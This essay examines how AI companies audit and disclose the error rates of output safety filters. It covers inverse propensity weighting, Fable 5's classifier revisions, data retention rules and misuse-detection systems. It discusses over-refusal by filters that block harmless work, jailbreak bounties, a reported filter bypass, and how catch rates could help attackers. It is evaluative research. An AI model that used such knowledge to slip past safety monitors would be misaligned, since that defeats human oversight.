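Randomised pass-through delivers a small random share of the responses that the filter would have blocked. Stripe, a payments company, has used the method in fraud detection. Michael Manapat, then a manager there, explained it in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his example, a model blocks any payment with a risk score above 50. A year later, the company trains a new model the same way on the same amount of data, but the new model performs much worse. Manapat says this is mainly because the first model had removed the payments that the new one needed to learn from.

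Stripe's remedy was to let some of those payments through and weight the results by one divided by their chance of getting through. This is inverse propensity weighting:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum covers every case that went through, yᵢ is 1 if case i was fraudulent and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the system would let it through.

In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and the system lets 5% of them through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each counts 20 times because the system let through only one in 20, so about 80,000 of the high-scoring payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. Real fraud is much rarer, at about one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*, so a real test would find fewer cases and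 have wider margins of error.

Letting through a flat 5% of the payments the model would block wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends letting more through just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. For each payment, Stripe logs the score, the probability of letting it through, what the model would have done and what the system did. Stripe can then use the same data to test any number of new models or thresholds. If a payment scoring 65 had a 20% chance of being let through and proved fraudulent, it counts five times in the results of any rule that would block it.

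He also describes two problems that would affect an AI filter. First, the formula treats cases as independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times, so the system should make one decision for the whole session. An AI filter should likewise decide once for a whole conversation, including any repeated requests. Second, a payment with a one in 10,000 chance of being let through counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left its 90-day window.

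For chatbots, the biggest obstacle may be a shortage of feedback. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 low-risk responses and the developer lets 2% of them through. Users then see 200 responses, each representing 50 that the filter blocked. If 5% of users leave a rating, the developer gets 10 ratings, each representing 1,000 blocked responses. If seven are positive, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate is 40% to 89%. That interval doesn't account for the tendency of unhappy users to rate more often.

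Automatically recorded behaviour gives better results. If the blocked responses were code edits and the software logged whether each of the 200 users accepted the edit, an acceptance rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the filter normally substitutes a weaker model's answer, the developer could also compare the 200 users with those who received the substitute. Because users were assigned to the two groups at random, any difference beyond random variation would be an effect of the filter.

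### Where pass-through is indefensible

If the developer in World A let 2% of all its blocked responses through, 556 more responses per million would reach users, and 360 of those would be harmful. The developer would be deliberately adding 18% to the 2,000 harmful responses per million that already get past the filter.

Stripe can measure the cost of its experiment in dollars. Manapat imagines a risk team deliberately allowing $10,000 of fraud a month, and a company can repay the cardholders affected, whereas nobody can repay the victim of a poisoning, who also never agreed to take part. "Low-risk" therefore has to mean both that harm is unlikely and that the worst plausible result is mild. Mild swearing and ordinary debugging questions that resemble hacking could qualify. Instructions for weapons, sexual material involving children, encouragement of suicide and working attack code could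 not, even at odds of one in a million. An agent's irreversible actions should be excluded too.

The classifier's score is not enough to make this distinction, because a low score on a question about a pathogen may be a mistake, so the developer needs to exclude whole subjects before the random draw. It should also tell users in general terms that it runs such tests, although it can't mark individual responses without affecting how people react to them.

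The weighting formula cannot be used for the excluded subjects, because the chance of delivery there is zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the experts' decision in place of the outcome where the chance of observing a case is below 5%, and inverse weights for the rest. A developer could similarly use pass-through for mild subjects and careful human review for dangerous ones, as long as it relied on the reviewers' judgement and not on the filter's.

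Reviewers can count the dangerous answers the filter stopped, and experts can judge whether the instructions would have worked. But the developer still won't know how many of the people who asked would have used the instructions, or how many would have succeeded only with the model's help. Trusted-access programmes can't provide this information, because they are designed to keep out the people most likely to cause harm.

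## What have AI companies disclosed about auditing their filters?

Outsiders who want to know how often a filter makes mistakes depend mostly on what its owner publishes. Anthropic described three versions of Claude Fable 5's filters within two months, so its announcements show one case fairly closely. The announcements include much more detail about what the filters should block than about how often they block something else.

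### Fable 5's filters from June to November 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic later explained that waiting to develop a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The launch announcement gave only one trigger rate, under 5% of sessions, for all subjects combined.

Anthropic also described outside attempts to get past the filters. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic mentions no outside test in the announcement of how often the filters stopped harmless requests.

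Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to the model because it had learned of the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing the filters. Anthropic suspended access and trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which it announced on 30 June. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It therefore accepted more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging to block something it considered low-risk.

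The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement was about how well they resist misuse, and Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives. In Mercor's test, Fable 5's score on debugging from system records fell by 19 points after the re-release. The drop may reflect extra false positives, but it doesn't show how many requests the filter blocked.

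The biology revision of 7 August made the filters less strict. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then wrote new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful content and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

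The announcement doesn't mention a human review of requests that the old filter had blocked, although Anthropic had said it stored them partly to find false positives. The company may have done such a review, but it did not publish the most useful result, the share of blocks that were wrong.

An 85% cut could come from a very good revision or a fairly bad one. The numbers in both columns below are invented and start from 1,000 biology fallbacks.

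| | Good revision | Bad revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Fallbacks before** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Correct blocks before | 140 | 300 |
| Wrong blocks before | 860 | 700 |
| **Fallbacks after** | **150** | **150** |
| Correct blocks after | 140 | 120 |
| Wrong blocks after | 10 | 30 |
| Requests that should be blocked but now pass | 0 | 180 |

Anthropic's check on harmful content is a reason to expect something closer to the good revision. But a filter that "generally" triggers could catch 99% of requests for harmful content or only 80%, and that difference matters a great deal in biology.

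The reduction in real use may also differ from the reduction in tests. If biologists who had given up on Fable 5 came back and the number of biology requests doubled, there would be 300 fallbacks instead of 150, a fall of 70%. The benefits also varied by topic. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so a virologist might have noticed hardly any change.

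Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which it designated as "Covered Models" on 31 August and 9 November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the special data storage rules for this category but gives no trigger rate for either version, so it doesn't show whether the August improvement lasted.

### Who may read a blocked conversation?

The launch announcement said that keeping traffic for 30 days would help defend against complex attacks and reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* now explains the policy only in terms of misuse, especially patterns that show up across many requests.

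By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when an automated safety system flags something as potentially harmful.

These rules would probably allow a review of wrongly blocked responses, because a classifier has already flagged each one. But to estimate how much the filter misses, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged responses. The help page doesn't describe such sampling, though the words "for example" don't rule it out.

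The rules also differ between groups of customers:

| Customer | What Anthropic keeps | Who can review flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Chats, which it removes within 30 days if the user deletes them; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Anthropic |
| Business on standard terms | 30 days of traffic, or longer after a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
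| Business with temporary zero retention | No stored conversations | Nobody at Anthropic |
| Business that stores its own monitoring data | Data stays in the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |

Consumer chats can also help train filters. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train its Safeguards team's models, even if the user has not agreed to let their chats train Claude. This could reduce false positives if reviewers correct the flags first. But a training set of only flagged chats would omit harmful chats that every detector missed.

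The last row of the table describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the safeguards entered public beta in November. Their automated systems look for misuse across many sessions and send flags directly to the customer.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that people are useful for "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Many customers in regulated industries told the company that these reviewers had to be their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see legal advice or reports on drug safety. This is a good reason, but it leaves the reviewers' findings with the customer. If a bank's analysts find that 90 of 100 flags are wrong, Anthropic won't know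 unless the bank tells it.

Anthropic's real-time filters still check the traffic of customers with zero data retention. If the filters block a request from one of these customers, such as a bank, Anthropic keeps no text that would show whether the block was right. Banks, hospitals and law firms probably ask different questions from other customers, so a false positive rate measured on stored traffic may not apply to them.

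### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic's most precise figures come from its research on constitutional classifiers, which are filters it trains from written rules. The reported drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may compare slightly different measures. Anthropic describes the older figure as an increase in refusals, while the newer one includes every query flagged in the silent test on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic.

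Suppose a filter flags 50 of 100,000 queries and the model would have refused 20 of them anyway. The flag rate is 0.05%, but refusals increase by only 0.03 percentage points. This difference would make the newer filter look slightly worse than it is, so it doesn't cast doubt on the improvement.

Neither number can be compared directly with Fable 5's "under 5% of sessions". If a session had 20 queries and flags were spread at random, a filter that flagged 0.05% of queries would affect about 1% of sessions. Fable 5's filters would then be up to five times as likely to interrupt a session, even though the raw percentages differ by a factor of up to 100.

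These rates also leave out what the filters missed. To find those failures, Anthropic relies heavily on people who attack its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours of such testing, in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence of how hard the filter is to defeat, but it gives no estimate of how many harmful responses reach ordinary users.

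Anthropic published the miss rate and the false-positive rate of a classifier that detects harmful conversations about nuclear weapons. In tests on synthetic conversations, the classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company then ran it on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic and said that it worked well there too.

A filter can score perfectly on harmless test cases and still make many mistakes in real use. If the test had contained 300 harmless conversations (an invented number), the filter could still have had a false positive rate of 1%, or 10,000 wrong flags per million harmless conversations.

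### Looking for misuse that the filters missed

Filters that act in real time have to be fast and use little compute. A slower check can run afterwards. In May 2025, Anthropic said it used more powerful offline classifiers to find attempts to get past its filters.

More recently, it has had Claude assess its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that the system adds a short instruction after each response. Claude then reports:

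- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm;
- how urgently a person should review it;
- whether Claude refused;
- a one-sentence explanation.

Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Since June, Anthropic has also used it to find large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and to help improve its other classifiers.

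That discovery is the best evidence that the method works, because the percentages measure agreement with another AI classifier rather than with people. If both systems miss the same kind of harm, the 78% agreement figure will not reflect it.

A 1% false positive rate would also give reviewers a lot of work. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would find 780 of those and flag another 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The priority scores should help reviewers choose which flagged conversations to read. But the assessment comes after a response, so it may add little when a filter stops the request before Fable 5 writes anything.

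Anthropic used an older system, Clio, to look for both kinds of error (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model summarises conversations and groups similar ones into clusters, so that staff can read descriptions of the clusters instead of the conversations. The team compared Clio's rating of how concerning each cluster was with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers.

Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests. They had also wrongly flagged people seeking help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players working out combat statistics. Clusters are good at revealing repeated mistakes like these, but a rare mistake may never form a cluster, and Clio can make the same mistakes as the classifiers because it also relies on a language model.

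In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues described how OpenAI sampled text for its moderation model. They scored a random batch of production traffic with the current model, then chose text for people to label: some at random, some with high scores, and some about which the model was most uncertain.

The random part could reveal harmful text that the model had confidently scored as safe, which the other two parts would rarely contain. But the purpose was to train a better model, not to publish how often the current one was wrong in real use. The paper also predates ChatGPT's release, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI audits its filters now.

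### Eleven months without a filter or a log

An audit can also fail because the records don't exist. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

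The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no count of blocks or flags could have alerted anyone. The affected traffic was the kind of truncated data that an analyst could not have corrected for without the original transcripts, which Anthropic still had.

It later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

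| Source | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate adversarial testing | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

The 62 others amount to about one in every two million exchanges. That low rate is reassuring, but a model did the screening, so the count excludes anything the model missed. Anthropic says many of the outside vendors that supplied the workers also lacked adequate screening.

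Because of the same mistake, people could see and rate biology answers that the classifiers would normally have blocked. Anthropic could run its current filter over these transcripts to see which answers it would have removed and how people had rated them. The results would not show what the public would have thought, because the workers were not ordinary users and many were deliberately testing the model.

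Anthropic worries most that there could be other gaps like this one. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that this was the right worry and found it telling that such mistakes last so long and affect so much traffic. A simple precaution would be to send known test requests through every route into the model each day and check that the filter blocks and records them.

### What outsiders know about other companies

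Some companies sell or release their filters separately, so outsiders can test them without needing access to user data. Proebsting and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way, and Meta has published the weights of its Llama Guard filters. Microsoft researchers, working with Goodfire, published the error rate of Microsoft's filter on a test set they had prepared. None of this shows how often a filter triggers for a company's own users.

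Disclosure about training on human feedback has similar gaps. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. It treats the collection of human preferences as both survey research and content moderation, since it gathers people's opinions and determines what a model may say.

D'Alonzo and colleagues assessed the training methods as surveys and found that they fell short of established standards, for example in defining the population whose opinions they were meant to represent. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements. The researchers concluded that developers currently disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whether deployed models reflect a range of values.

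Their study is not about output filters, but an unreported filter would make the problem worse. Survey researchers normally report whom they contacted and how many people answered. If a developer trains on users' ratings without reporting which responses its filter withheld, outsiders can't tell which responses the ratings represent, even if they know who the users were.

### Why companies withhold detail

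Anthropic says it removed some text from the public version of its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 because the text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify this. Some outside reviewers can see the removed text.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to keep some details of a filter secret. An exact threshold, or a set of examples that only just passed, would help people who wanted to get past the filter. Even a catch rate could help a little, because attackers who knew that a filter missed one in 20 requests of a certain kind would know it was worth trying 20 times.

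The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold the share of blocks that were wrong in a broad category such as cybersecurity. An attacker who learns that 60% of blocked requests were harmless still doesn't know how to make a harmful request look like one of them. Anthropic has already published a list of the activities that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should block or allow, which is more useful to attackers. Error rates for very narrow subjects would be more sensitive, because they could show where the filter is weakest.

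Companies could reasonably keep a classifier's design secret, but customers need to know how often a product will wrongly refuse their work. Each company has a selfish reason not to disclose this, since the first to publish a high false positive rate would look worse than competitors that published nothing. A rule requiring every company to report its rate would remove that disadvantage.

Totals reveal nothing about any one user, so privacy is no reason to withhold them. For catch rates and other figures that might help attackers, a company could give the details to a government tester such as CAISI or UK AISI and publish only the tester's conclusions.

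Anthropic already has such arrangements for outside tests of misuse. It pays researchers who find ways past its filters and has promised to monitor the main channels for reporting them around the clock. It tells developers who think a filter has wrongly blocked a request to contact its API support team. The company will therefore probably hear about a dangerous gap in its filters sooner than about an unnecessary block.

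The table shows what its three announcements disclosed about Fable 5's filters.

| | Launch, 9 June | Cybersecurity revision, 30 June | Biology revision, 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Under 5% of sessions | No figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| False positive rate | No figure | No figure, but higher in routine coding | No figure, but lower in biology |
| Harmful requests stopped | All single-message cyberattack requests in one partner's test | Over 99% for one reported technique | No figure; the filter "generally" still triggers |
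| Source of the figures | Early use and tests | Tests of the reported technique | Company tests |
| Standard business retention | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Outside access | Bug bounty, adversarial testers and UK AISI | CAISI | Experts who commented on the rules |
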